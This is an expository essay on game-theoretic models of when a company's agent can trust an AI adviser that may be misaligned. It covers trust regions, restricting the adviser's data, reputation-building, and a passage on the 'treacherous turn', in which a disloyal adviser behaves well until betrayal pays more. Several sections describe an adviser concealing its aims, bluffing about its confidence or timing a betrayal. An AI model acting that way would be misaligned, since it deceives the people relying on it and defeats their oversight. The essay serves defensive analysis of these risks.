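The agent takes reports between those limits, the trust region, at face value and treats any report outside the region as if it lay on the nearest boundary. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one of this kind, for any finite number of states of the world and for agents with private information. An agent with private information combines it with the accepted or adjusted report by Bayes' rule. It never gains by distorting that information, because a response that isn't optimal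 for any belief does worse in every state than some response that is.

With more than two states, "nearest" needs a definition. Dworczak and Smolin use the Bregman distance, which here is the payoff the agent would lose by acting on one belief if another were correct. In the true-or-false case with squared losses, it is the square of the ordinary distance. The trust region is always connected, but its shape can be complicated when there are many states.

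### Finding the boundaries

Let l be the lower boundary. Everything in the supplier example is symmetric, so the upper boundary is 1 − l. An honest adviser reports a number below l with probability l, and its average belief in those cases is l/2. A hostile adviser sends a low report whenever it thinks the supplier is probably reliable. This has probability 1/2, and its average belief in those cases is 3/4. After a low report, the average probability that the supplier is reliable is therefore

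(α × l × l/2 + (1 − α) × 1/2 × 3/4) / (α × l + (1 − α) × 1/2).

If this were above l, the agent would be ordering too little after low reports and should raise the boundary. If it were below l, the agent should lower it. At the best boundary the two are equal, which simplifies to

αl² + (1 − α)l − 3(1 − α)/4 = 0.

With α = 0.8, l is about 0.33, so the agent accepts reports between 0.33 and 0.67 as they stand. With α = 0.95, the region widens to between 0.17 and 0.83. These figures and those in the table are calculated from Dworczak and Smolin's equations. For comparison, the expected loss is 0.25 for an agent that ignores the adviser and splits the order equally, and 0.1667 for an agent whose adviser is certainly honest.

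| α | Trust region | Worst-case expected loss using the region | Worst-case expected loss taking all reports at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.2474 | 0.4000 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.2253 | 0.2833 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.2031 | 0.2250 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.1876 | 0.1958 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.1717 | 0.1725 |

An agent that believes everything the adviser says does worse than one that ignores the adviser unless α is above 6/7 (about 0.86). When α is between 0.5 and 6/7, the trust region makes the adviser worth consulting. When α is 0.5 or less, the region shrinks to the single point 0.5, and the agent ignores the adviser.

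The region widens slowly as α approaches 1. Even when the agent is 99 percent sure that the adviser is honest, it should never give the new supplier more than 92 percent of the order. When α is close to 1, the distance between the boundary and 0 or 1 shrinks roughly with the square root of 1 − α, so halving that distance requires cutting the chance of a hostile adviser to a quarter of its previous value.

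The boundaries also depend on how much an honest adviser would know. In this example, an honest adviser rarely has a belief near 0 or 1, so a near-certain report is suspicious. If an honest adviser always knew for certain whether the supplier was reliable, the boundaries would be 1 − α and α. With α = 0.8, the agent would then go as far as 80 percent of the order, rather than 67 percent.

Dworczak and Smolin's own example is a doctor who decides whether to order further tests, using her own examination and an AI system's reading of an x-ray. When missing an illness and testing a healthy patient are equally bad, the boundaries follow the same formula as in the supplier example. With α = 0.75, the trust region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose the AI system reports a 99 percent chance of illness and the doctor's examination alone suggests 30 percent. She treats the report as 64 percent, combines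 it with her own evidence to get about 43 percent, and doesn't order the test. If she had taken the report at face value, she would have reached 98 percent.

If missing an illness is the worse mistake, the region moves upwards, so the doctor accepts alarming reports more readily and cuts back reassuring ones more. In general, the region leans towards beliefs at which new information changes the agent's best action least, where a false report does less harm.

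### A rule that needs no commitment

An agent using a trust region can keep its right to change its mind, which it would have to give up under delegation in Dessein's model. Suppose α is 0.8, the adviser reports 0.05 and the agent follows its rule by placing 33 percent of the order with the new supplier. It would want to break the rule only if it concluded that the supplier's chance of being reliable was not 33 percent.

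A hostile adviser can distribute its lies so that 33 percent is the right conclusion. For example, it can lie so that about 39 percent of reports of 0.05 are false, but only about 6 percent of reports of 0.30. When it sends these false reports, its actual estimate of the chance that the supplier is reliable averages 0.75. The chance that the supplier is reliable is then 0.61 × 0.05 + 0.39 × 0.75 after a report of 0.05, and 0.94 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.75 after a report of 0.30, both about 0.33. Only an honest adviser sends reports inside the region, so the agent has no reason to doubt those either.

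The hostile adviser chooses this pattern because it leaves the agent with the least to gain from responding well. The two are playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, when there are finitely many possible beliefs and private signals, the game has an equilibrium in which the agent uses a trust region. They construct such an equilibrium directly for the true-or-false case with a continuous range of beliefs. The agent can guarantee itself the same payoff whether it chooses its rule first or responds after learning the hostile adviser's strategy.

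The company can therefore also publish its rule. The worst-case score is already calculated for an adviser that responds to the rule in the most damaging way, so an adviser that reads the agent's code can't push the payoff below that score.

Here, the agent learns the adviser's exact belief when that belief is moderate but loses the detail when it is extreme. In Crawford and Sobel's game, by contrast, an adviser with a known bias can only report intervals.

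### Jamming the honest signal

If the adviser is likely enough to be hostile, its advice can be worthless. Suppose the adviser knows for certain whether the supplier is reliable, and α is 0.4. If a hostile adviser lies five times out of six, a reliable supplier gets a good report with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6, or 0.5. An unreliable supplier gets one with probability 0.6 × 5/6, which is also 0.5. The report then carries no information, even though an honest adviser's report would always be accurate.

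This kind of jamming is impossible when α is above 1/2. If α is 0.6, reports are right at least 60 percent of the time, even if the hostile adviser always lies.

Dworczak and Smolin call the highest α at which jamming is possible the minimal viable alignment, and show that for N possible states it lies between 1/N and 1/2. It is as low as 1/N when, for example, exactly one of four suppliers is good, each is equally likely to be the one, and an honest adviser knows which. To jam the signal, a hostile adviser would have to make each supplier's chance of being named the same whichever supplier was good. That chance is at least α, because an honest adviser would name the supplier if it were good. The four chances add up to at least 4α but no more than 1, so jamming fails when α is above 1/4. With α = 0.3, an agent that follows the advice picks the good supplier at least 30 percent of the time,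 compared with 25 percent by guessing.

An adviser that is probably hostile can therefore still be useful, because there are many ways to be wrong and a hostile adviser has to divide its lies among them. But this depends on what an honest adviser would know. If that adviser knew only whether the good supplier was at home or abroad, it would have two possible beliefs, and the threshold would return to 1/2. In general, if an honest adviser has K possible beliefs and none is a linear combination of the others, the threshold is 1/K.

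Adding states doesn't always help either. Dworczak and Smolin give an example in which the honest adviser's beliefs are spread evenly in every direction around a central point. Whatever the hostile adviser believes, it can push the agent towards the exact opposite belief, and the threshold is 1/2 however many states there are.

An adviser that passes the threshold is worth something in any decision where every bit of information has value, but it may not be worth its fee. In the supplier example, α = 0.6 is above the threshold of 1/2, but consulting the adviser reduces the expected loss by only about 1 percent.

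### When the agent can only say yes or no

The trust region works by replacing a drastic response with a milder one. If the agent can only place an order or not place it, no milder response exists. Dworczak and Smolin show that, when the agent also has no private information, the best rule is almost always to believe everything the adviser says or none of it.

Let G be the expected gain from ordering in the cases where an honest adviser would recommend it, with every other case counted as zero. Let L be the expected loss from ordering in the cases where it would advise against it, counted in the same way. An agent that follows an honest adviser earns G. If it follows a hostile one, it orders exactly when it shouldn't, and loses L. Following the advice therefore earns

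αG − (1 − α)L.

Without advice, the agent would earn 0 by always declining or G − L by always ordering. Following the advice beats declining if α is above L/(L + G), and beats ordering if α is above G/(L + G). The agent should therefore trust the adviser when

α > max(L, G)/(L + G).

This threshold is never below 1/2. It looks much like the one-shot threshold L/(G + L) for the probability that a piece of advice is good, but the symbols mean different things. In the one-shot rule, G and L are the payoffs from a single good or bad recommendation, while here each is an average that also reflects how often such cases arise. α is the probability that the adviser is honest, so it doesn't depend on what the adviser recommends, whereas the probability that the order is good does.

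The formula also takes the larger of L and G because the agent has to decide whether to believe warnings as well as recommendations to buy. Suppose 95 percent of orders are good and gain 10, while 5 percent are bad and lose 90. Then G is 9.5 and L is 4.5, so the agent would earn 5 on average by always ordering. The threshold for α is 9.5/14, or about 0.68, compared with a one-shot threshold of 0.9 for a single order.

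With α = 0.6, the agent can accept a recommendation to order, because the order is good with probability 0.97 even if a hostile adviser always lies. A warning, however, is more likely to be a hostile adviser's lie about a good order than an honest adviser's report of a bad one. The order is still good with probability 0.93 after a warning, which is above the 0.9 threshold, so the agent should order anyway. At α = 0.7, the probability after a warning falls to 0.89, and the agent should follow the advice. Where most orders are good, the main danger from a hostile adviser is that it will persuade the company not to place them.

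### Choosing what the AI system may know

In the trust-region model, the agent takes the adviser's information as given and would never gain by revealing its own. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask what information a decision maker should let a possibly misaligned AI system use. In their model, the decision maker delegates the selection of cases to the AI system but can limit how many cases the system selects and how informative its data are.

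Their example is a medical treatment, but the numbers also apply to orders. Suppose the company gains 1 if an order succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and 4/9 of the proposed orders in some category would succeed. Without help, the company does best by placing none of them. It is willing to let the adviser choose which ones to place, but it puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best.

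If the company gives the adviser unrestricted data and tells it to place 4/9 of the orders, at best it picks exactly the good ones, for a payoff of 4/9, and at worst it picks only bad ones, for −4/9. The weighted payoff is −1/9, so the company would rather do without the adviser. Changing the number of orders doesn't help, because with unrestricted data any gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

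Now suppose the company supplies only data that can show an order's chance of success to be as high as 1 but never below 1/3. It also lowers the share of orders to 1/6. In the best case, all the selected orders succeed and the payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them succeed and the payoff is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3), or −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. The weighted payoff is 5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6, or 1/36, which is the best the company can do with these weights.

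The restriction is lopsided because the company would place no orders without advice. An honest adviser needs to find orders that are very likely to succeed, and evidence of failure mainly helps a hostile adviser find the worst ones. When more than half of the orders are good, the company places them all by default, so the adviser's job is to find the bad ones. Fudenberg and Liang show that the restriction then reverses. The company should allow data that clearly identify bad orders and may need to limit data that clearly identify good ones, because a hostile adviser would cancel the good orders.

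They also find that the company should hand over groups of cases in a simple order, starting with those whose success rate is closest to 1/2. In their example with three age groups, where the treatment succeeds for 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients, an increasingly cautious decision maker withdraws the AI system first from the group at 1/10, then from the group at 7/10 and last from the group at 4/9. For a group near 1/2, the decision maker can set the floor on success (or, above 1/2, the corresponding ceiling) close to the break-even point, which keeps the worst case mild.

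These results assume that the company controls what the adviser knows. That's plausible for a system that reads patient records supplied by a hospital, but much less so for the purchasing adviser. Its owner already has data on thousands of suppliers, so withholding the company's own records would do little to limit what the adviser could exploit. Even a hospital would need to know that its data could never identify a patient with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. Fudenberg and Liang assume the decision maker can choose such bounds, and leave the question of how to derive them from real data to future work.

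### Is the worst case the right case?

Few people expect a misaligned AI adviser to aim to minimise its user's payoff. The adviser in the purchasing example pursues commissions, and the company's losses are a side effect. A rule designed for an enemy may therefore seem too cautious.

Dworczak and Smolin reply that the agent uses the rule because it can't rule out any output, and that it needn't believe the system is malicious. Misalignment can take many forms, and users may not be able to tell whether a recommendation is noisy, biased or harmful. By that reasoning, α is the probability that the reports are truthful and accurate, and the remaining probability covers faults as well as disloyalty. Fudenberg and Liang likewise say that a system is misaligned if its effective objective differs from the designer's, even if it isn't malicious or deceptive. But a different objective isn't necessarily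 an opposite one, and the worst-case calculations in both models use an opposite one.

The supplier example gives an idea of how much this caution raises the expected loss. Suppose the untruthful adviser is a paid promoter that always reports a probability of 1. With α = 0.8, an agent that knew this would disregard reports of exactly 1 and believe all the others, for an expected loss of about 0.183. Against the same promoter, the trust region gives an expected loss of about 0.208, roughly 0.025 higher, but it doesn't rely on a guess about the adviser's motives. If the agent did rely on that guess and the adviser turned out to be hostile, the adviser could report 0.99 instead of 1, and the expected loss would be about 0.28, worse than if the agent ignored the adviser altogether. A company that has good evidence of what its adviser is paid to do should use that evidence, but one that is merely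 guessing has a fairly strong reason to use the trust region.

Ignoring the possibility of deception can also harm an agent that learns over time. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers an agent that learns from an expert's data, some of which the expert selected to mislead the agent. Once the misleading share passes a threshold that depends on the problem, the agent becomes "confidently wrong", and its losses keep growing for as long as it continues.

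The other objection, that nobody can tell the agent what α is, is harder to answer. Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, and their rule is only as good as that number. Their thresholds help a little, since an agent that is sure α exceeds 1/2 knows that the adviser has some value in any decision where all information is useful. But the agent still needs a figure for α to set the boundaries of the trust region.

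The agent doesn't need to know α exactly. For any fixed rule, the worst-case score is linear in α, so an agent unsure which of several values is right can use their average, weighted by the probability it gives each. If it can only give a range and wants a guarantee that holds across all of it, it should use the lowest value, because a lower α never improves the score.

Moderate errors in estimating α also add little to the loss in the supplier example. If α is really 0.8 but the agent uses the region for 0.95, its worst-case expected loss is 0.240 instead of 0.225. If α is really 0.95 but the agent uses the region for 0.8, the loss is 0.199 instead of 0.188. Overestimating α is more dangerous, because using the region for 0.95 is worse than ignoring the adviser if the true α is below about 0.77.

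Fudenberg and Liang treat the weight on the worst case as the decision maker's preference, so they don't need a probability. The company can then see what it would gain from each degree of caution, but it cannot discover that its weight was wrong. Their model covers a single decision. They suggest that a decision maker who dealt with the system repeatedly could learn from early results whether it was aligned, but would risk some harm while doing so.

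## Credibility earned on small matters

An agent that consults the same adviser repeatedly can estimate the alignment probability from the adviser's record. Most of that record will come from small orders, because a careful company starts with them. Whether the record justifies relying on the adviser for a large order depends on how a disloyal adviser would have behaved on the small ones.

### What the agent can learn from a clean record

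Suppose the agent puts the probability of loyalty at 0.7. A loyal adviser always reports truthfully, a disloyal one does so with probability h, and the agent finds out after each order whether the report was true. By Bayes' rule, after n truthful reports in a row the probability of loyalty is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × hⁿ).

If a disloyal adviser would report truthfully on each order with probability h = 0.9, twenty truthful reports raise the probability that the adviser is loyal from 0.7 to about 0.95, because a disloyal adviser would report truthfully on all twenty orders only 12 percent of the time. If a disloyal adviser would always tell the truth for now, h is 1 and the probability stays at 0.7, however many truthful reports the adviser makes.

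The agent rarely knows h. Suppose it thinks a disloyal adviser is equally likely to be careless, with h at 0.9, or patient, telling the truth until a large order comes along. Twenty truthful reports then raise the probability of loyalty to 0.81, and no number of them can raise it above 0.82. The record gradually rules out a careless adviser but not a patient one, whose probability rises slightly, from 0.15 to about 0.17. The record is much better evidence of competence, since an adviser that knew nothing about suppliers could not have produced it.

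### Friend or enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who doesn't know whether its adviser is a friend, who shares its interests, or an enemy, whose interests are the opposite. They deal with each other repeatedly, and some decisions matter more than others. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to give it. At some point, the enemy may benefit more from using that credibility to deceive the agent.

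In a version with two orders, each order involves a new supplier that is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and the adviser knows which. The agent chooses what share of each order to give the supplier, with the same squared loss as in the trust-region example. The second order is W times as large as the first, so its loss is weighted by W. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy wants to maximize the agent's total loss. The agent learns whether the first report was true before it places the second order.

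The enemy lies about the second order because it no longer needs to protect its reputation. If the agent then believes the advisor is loyal with probability b, it gives the recommended supplier a share of b and loses Wb² when the recommendation is a lie. If the agent had caught the enemy lying about the first order, it would have ignored the second report and lost W/4. Avoiding detection on the first order is therefore worth W(b² − 1/4) to the enemy.

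On the first order, let m be the overall probability that the report is false. The agent allows for this by staying a distance of m from the recommended share. A lie then costs the agent (1 − m)² and the truth costs it m², so the enemy gains 1 − 2m by lying. In equilibrium, an enemy that sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth must be indifferent between the two:

1 − 2m = W(b² − 1/4), where b = 0.7/(1 − m).

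If W is above about 4.2, the enemy gains more from keeping its cover than from any lie about the first order, so it always tells the truth about that order.

| Size of second order relative to first | Chance that an enemy lies about the first order | Probability of loyalty after a truthful first report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.70 |

The more important the second order, the less the agent learns from the first. When W is 5, the agent puts the chance of loyalty at only 0.7 but can still follow the first report completely, because an enemy would also tell the truth. It should follow the second report less closely. A company learns almost nothing about its adviser's loyalty from a series of tiny orders before a huge one. To learn more, it should increase its orders gradually, so that a disloyal adviser is always tempted to lie about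 the current one.

People don't always allow for this. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), participants played a longer game of this kind. Most of those receiving advice were not cautious in the key round if they had seen no lie before it.

### How large a temptation the adviser will resist

As in Kreps's trust game, future business can keep even a disloyal adviser honest if the relationship has no fixed end. Suppose the adviser earns v in every round in which the agent uses it. A betrayal brings an extra gain of g once, after which the agent never uses the adviser again. Write δ for the adviser's discount factor. By betraying, it gives up v in every later round, which is worth

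δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

today. The adviser therefore stays honest as long as g is at most δv/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, this stake limit is 9. With δ = 0.5 it is only 1, and with δ = 0.99 it is 99.

The company can stay within the limit by keeping each order small enough that the adviser would gain less than 9 from a betrayal. Splitting a large order helps only if the company can discover a betrayal on one part before it places the next. If discovery takes T rounds, the adviser can collect g in each of them, and the limit falls to δᵀv/(1 − δᵀ). When T is 5, the limit is about 1.4 instead of 9. Slow discovery is a serious problem in purchasing because a badly chosen component may take months to fail.

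An adviser may also resist a tempting betrayal because it expects a more profitable one later. Suppose it knows that an order five rounds from now will let it gain 50. It would betray that order, because 50 is above the limit. Waiting is worth about 33 to it today, with about 3.7 coming from the fees for five more rounds and about 29.5 from the later betrayal. It will therefore turn down any smaller gain now. A company that saw it pass up a gain of 20 might conclude that it was safe to trust with far more.

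### When the last round is known

Suppose the company announces that it will close the account after ten orders. On the tenth, the adviser has no future business to lose and will betray the company for any gain. The agent foresees this and ignores the tenth report. The adviser then has nothing to protect on the ninth order either, so the agent should ignore that report too. The same reasoning continues back to the first order, so a disloyal adviser has no reason to be honest on any of them.

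This argument assumes that the agent knows the adviser is disloyal. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give an example in which doubt about the adviser's loyalty restores cooperation. Their example is about a board filling a political post, but it also fits a company choosing an adviser. In each of five rounds, the company can take a dependable alternative worth 0.5 or use an adviser worth 1 if it serves the company and 0 if it betrays it. A disloyal adviser gets 2 if it serves the company, 3 if it betrays it, and 1 if the company doesn't use it. The probability that the adviser is loyal is 1/3, so in a single round the company would choose the alternative.

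In one equilibrium of the five-round game, the company uses the adviser in each of the first four rounds. A disloyal adviser serves the company faithfully for three rounds, betrays it half the time in the fourth, and always betrays it in the fifth if used. Betrayal in the fourth round earns the adviser 3, then 1 in the fifth, when the company doesn't use it. Faithful service earns 2, then an even chance of 3 or 1, because the company uses the adviser half the time in the fifth round. The expected total is 4 either way, so the adviser is willing to do either.

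The probability of loyalty stays at 1/3 throughout the first three rounds and rises to 1/2 only after good service in the fourth. The company still expects a total of about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from the alternative. Reputation can therefore protect an agent that is learning nothing about its adviser's loyalty. Good behaviour is poor evidence of loyalty here because a disloyal adviser also has an incentive to behave well.

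### When a loyal adviser lies to look loyal

Concern for its reputation can also make a loyal adviser's advice worse. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser that shares the decision maker's interests but knows it might look biased. Unlike Sobel's enemy, the disloyal adviser in Morris's model always wants the same decision whatever the facts, like an adviser earning commission.

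Suppose again that the company faces two orders, but the adviser's information about each supplier is right only 75 percent of the time. The adviser is loyal with probability 0.7. A disloyal adviser wants the new supplier to get the largest possible share and earns the same commission on both orders. On the second order, a loyal adviser reports honestly and a disloyal one always recommends the supplier.

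If they also behave this way on the first order, a warning proves loyalty, since a disloyal adviser never gives one. A recommendation lowers the probability of loyalty from 0.7 to 0.37 if the supplier turns out to be unreliable. Even if the supplier turns out to be reliable, the probability falls to 0.64, because a disloyal adviser would have recommended the supplier too.

A loyal adviser with good news about the first supplier therefore has a reason to give a false warning. The company would make a worse choice now, but it would take the adviser's next recommendation more seriously. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that the adviser stays honest as long as the second order is less than about 21 times as important to the company as the first. Above that ratio, the loyal adviser cannot always tell the truth in equilibrium. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough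 compared with the first, the adviser's first report conveys no information.

The incentive to look loyal is self-defeating. If loyal advisers often give false warnings, the company becomes more suspicious of recommendations and gives less weight to either message. A disloyal adviser then gains little by recommending the supplier and may as well give warnings too, so a warning no longer proves loyalty.

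This mostly affects minor decisions that come before major ones, so a company that tests its adviser with small orders may get distorted advice from a loyal adviser as well as good behaviour from a disloyal one. The company can weigh that distortion against two benefits: a disloyal adviser that cares about its reputation may sometimes hold back, and the company may learn which kind it has. Morris finds that when the first decision is more important than the second, a loyal adviser can tell the truth and reputation helps the company. He also constructs a case that has no last round and no informative equilibrium, even though the loyal adviser is extremely patient and the disloyal one extremely impatient, so a longer relationship isn't a sure remedy.

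The distortion depends on the bias having a known direction. If a company suspects that its adviser may be Sobel's enemy, who lies in both directions, a loyal adviser loses no reputation by telling the truth. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, identify circumstances in which concern for reputation makes unbiased experts take the supposedly offensive position. A company therefore can't correct for the distortion just by assuming that a loyal adviser always leans away from the bias it is suspected of.

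The company could reduce the problem by punishing false reports directly, if the adviser could prove afterwards what information it had. It could also pay for accuracy, which Morris's model rules out. An adviser that valued telling the truth for its own sake would be less tempted to give false warnings. That seems a reasonable aim for the people who train an AI adviser, though the company would still need to know that they had succeeded.

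### When honest advice drives customers away

In Morris's model, the company still receives advice, even if it's worthless. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that fear of looking bad can destroy the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) explains the mechanism with the original example of a car mechanic.

Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer gains 1 from the right repair, loses 2 from the wrong one, and gets 0 by staying away. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes only once and sees what the mechanic recommended to earlier customers, but not whether they needed it.

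Suppose the probability that the mechanic is honest starts at 0.7. An honest mechanic recommends a new engine half the time and a dishonest one always does, so each engine recommendation halves the odds that the mechanic is honest. Customers will come only if the probability of an honest diagnosis is at least 1/3. Two engine recommendations in a row reduce the probability that the mechanic is honest to 0.37. A third would reduce it to 0.23, and all customers would stay away from then on.

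If the third car really needs an engine, a patient and honest mechanic will still recommend a tune-up. This harms one customer but saves his future business by proving that he isn't the dishonest kind. The third customer can predict that he will recommend a tune-up whatever her car needs, which would lose her 0.5 on average, so she stays away. Two engine recommendations are now enough to end the business, so an honest mechanic will avoid making the second even when the car needs an engine. The second customer therefore stays away too, and the same reasoning then applies to the first. Ely and colleagues report that the honest mechanic's payoff falls towards 0 as he becomes more patient.

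An AI adviser could face a similar problem if its many clients could see its past recommendations but not whether those were justified. The company in the purchasing example is in a better position because it will need advice again, which gives it a reason to take a risk to learn about the adviser. A one-time customer has no reason to take a risk so that later customers can learn about the mechanic. Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. Ely and colleagues add that the losses can also be avoided if the mechanic is likely enough to be a type that is honest whatever happens to his reputation. As in Morris's model, it helps if a loyal adviser doesn't care how loyal it looks.

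### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the argument about patient disloyalty to an AI system that is becoming more capable. While the system is weak, it does best by cooperating, whatever its aims, because people could correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to prevent that, it may act on its real aims without warning. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Good behaviour before the turn therefore can't show that the system is safe.

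Growing capability raises the gain from betrayal. Suppose that gain starts at 1 and grows by 10 percent a round, with δ = 0.9 and v = 1 as before. It passes the stake limit of 9 after 24 rounds. But an adviser that expects the growth to continue will compare a gain of g from betraying now with the value of waiting one more round, which is 0.9 × (1 + 1.1g) today. Waiting is better until g reaches 90, so the adviser stays honest for 48 rounds and then betrays the company for a gain of about 97. Growth therefore lengthens the clean record that precedes a larger betrayal. If the betrayal also left the company unable to respond, the threat of ending the contract would no longer deter it.

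The agent also loses an advantage it has in Sobel's model, where it knows how important each decision is. A company can see that an order is unusually large, but it may not notice that its adviser has become able to do more damage with an ordinary order.

The main reply is that such an adviser needs foresight, stable aims and the ability to conceal them consistently. Without foresight, it won't give up a small gain today for a larger one later, and small tests will expose it. An AI system trained only to do well within each conversation may have no reason to prepare for a betrayal months away. Researchers can also measure how a particular language model reports when it has something to gain.

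A disloyal adviser also gains from waiting only if its aims last until the betrayal. If its developer retrains or replaces it, the later version may have different aims. Suppose the aims have a 5 percent chance of changing in each round, and the present version puts no value on what happens after they change. Its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.855. In the example with growing capability, it would then betray the company once the gain passed about 14, rather than 90. Unstable aims therefore lead a disloyal adviser to act sooner and do less damage, but they don't make it loyal.

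A disloyal adviser that is trying to look loyal has to hide its disloyalty in every report. If it gave itself away in one report out of a hundred, twenty clean reports would raise the probability of loyalty from 0.7 to only 0.74, but three hundred would raise it to about 0.98. This holds only if the agent can recognise a slip and the adviser's slips don't become rarer with practice.

These replies give the company some reason to value a long record, but they are weaker for more capable systems, which are probably better at planning and concealment. A record from a time when the adviser couldn't have planned a deception is evidence about its aims at that time. To rely on that record now, the company would need to know when the adviser became able to plan one and whether later training had changed its aims.

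## An adviser paid when it is used: the Confidence Game

In Sobel's model of credibility, the agent finds out after every order whether the adviser told the truth, but outside the model it may find out only by relying on the adviser. A company that turns down help never learns how well that help would have worked, so an adviser can influence how much evidence about itself exists.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an adviser that reports how confident it is about a task and earns a fee only if the agent hands the task over to it. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) expect hidden quality, hidden conduct and reputation to keep shaping labour markets once AI systems do some of the hired work.

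### A fee for every accepted task

Suppose the purchasing company needs a supplier for a new component, and finding a suitable one is worth 10 (in thousands of dollars). Its agent can do the search itself. This always succeeds but takes effort worth 4, leaving a net gain of 6. Or the agent can pay the adviser 1 to do the search. The adviser may fail, and it keeps the fee either way.

Each search is either easy or hard for the adviser, which succeeds 90 percent of the time on easy searches and 30 percent on hard ones. The adviser knows which kind it has and reports either high or low confidence. If the adviser succeeds with probability p, the agent expects 10p − 1 from handing over the search, which is more than 6 when p is above 0.7. The agent would therefore like to hand over the easy searches and keep the hard ones.

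The adviser has two hidden characteristics, honesty and ability. An honest adviser always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees over two rounds. A high-ability adviser finds more of its tasks easy than a low-ability one does. Suppose that, on average, 60 percent of tasks are easy. Without a report, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.66. This is below 0.7, so the agent would do every search itself.

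### How much honesty the agent needs

In the last round, a strategic adviser has no reputation left to protect. If the agent accepts only high reports, the adviser reports high confidence whatever the task. A high report then comes either from an easy task or from a strategic adviser bluffing about a hard one. Arghal and colleagues define the trust index as the odds between the two:

trust index = P(task is easy) / P(task is hard and adviser is strategic).

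If h is the probability that the adviser is honest, the index is 0.6/(0.4 × (1 − h)), or 1.5/(1 − h). The agent accepts a high report when the index is at least

(0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 2,

which means that h has to be at least 0.25. At exactly 0.25, a hundred tasks produce 60 high reports about easy tasks and 30 bluffs. The adviser would succeed at 54 of the easy tasks and 9 of the hard ones, and 63 out of 90 is 70 percent.

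Ability can make up for a lack of honesty. If only half of the tasks were easy, the agent would need h to be at least 0.5. If two-thirds were easy, it could accept high reports even from an adviser it knew to be strategic, because the average task would be worth handing over.

Arghal and colleagues call the set of beliefs about the adviser that pass this test a trust region. Dworczak and Smolin use the same term for a set of reports.

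### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the agent expects even strategic advisers to tell the truth in the first round. It then treats every high report as proof of an easy task, so a strategic adviser with a hard task can report high confidence and collect the fee. The adviser will fail 70 percent of the time, but the agent will attribute each failure to the bad luck that spoils one easy search in ten. The failure won't change the agent's belief about the adviser's honesty, because the agent thinks honest and strategic advisers report alike. With a truthful low report, the adviser would lose the fee and look less able, because the agent would learn that the task was hard. The strategic adviser therefore bluffs, contrary to what the agent expected.

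Arghal and colleagues prove that neither round has an equilibrium in which strategic advisers always report truthfully. For the first round, the proof depends on a rule that excludes any equilibrium whose last round is strictly worse for both sides than another one available at the same beliefs.

Without that rule, the agent could refuse all second-round work after a high first-round report and accept work after a low one. An adviser that valued the two fees equally would then earn one fee whatever it reported, so it would lose nothing by telling the truth. The agent's refusal can be rational, because an adviser that expects refusal has no reason to send useful reports. But both sides would do better if the agent accepted high reports, so the selection rule excludes this equilibrium. Even without the rule, the adviser never strictly gains from being truthful.

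### What one failure costs the adviser

Let k be how much the adviser values this round's fee relative to the next round's. The next round can represent all later business, so k may be well below 1 for a patient adviser.

If every strategic adviser bluffs, only honest ones ever report low confidence. A low report therefore proves honesty and secures the next fee, which is worth 1 on this scale. Bluffing about a hard task is worth k plus the probability that the agent will still trust the adviser afterwards. This probability depends on the adviser's reputation:

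- With a robust reputation, the adviser keeps the agent's trust even if it fails. Bluffing is worth k + 1, so it always bluffs.
- With a fragile reputation, it keeps that trust only if it succeeds, which happens 30 percent of the time. Bluffing is worth k + 0.3, so it bluffs every time only if k is above 0.7.
- With an exposed reputation, it loses that trust whether it succeeds or fails. Bluffing is worth only k, so it bluffs every time only if k is above 1.

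As in Morris's model, an adviser can lose reputation even after a success, because strategic advisers send high reports more often than honest ones.

The table assumes that the adviser is equally likely to find 65 percent or 55 percent of its tasks easy. Its figures come from Arghal and colleagues' formulas. The columns for success and failure give the agent's new belief when every strategic adviser bluffs.

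| Probability that the adviser is honest | Reputation | After a success | After a failure | Hard tasks bluffed, k = 0.35 | Hard tasks bluffed, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Exposed | 0.23 | 0.06 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.50 | Fragile | 0.45 | 0.15 | 41% | 100% |
| 0.80 | Robust | 0.77 | 0.41 | 100% | 100% |

In this example, the adviser's reputation is exposed when the probability of honesty is between 0.25 and about 0.28, fragile up to about 0.67, and robust above that.

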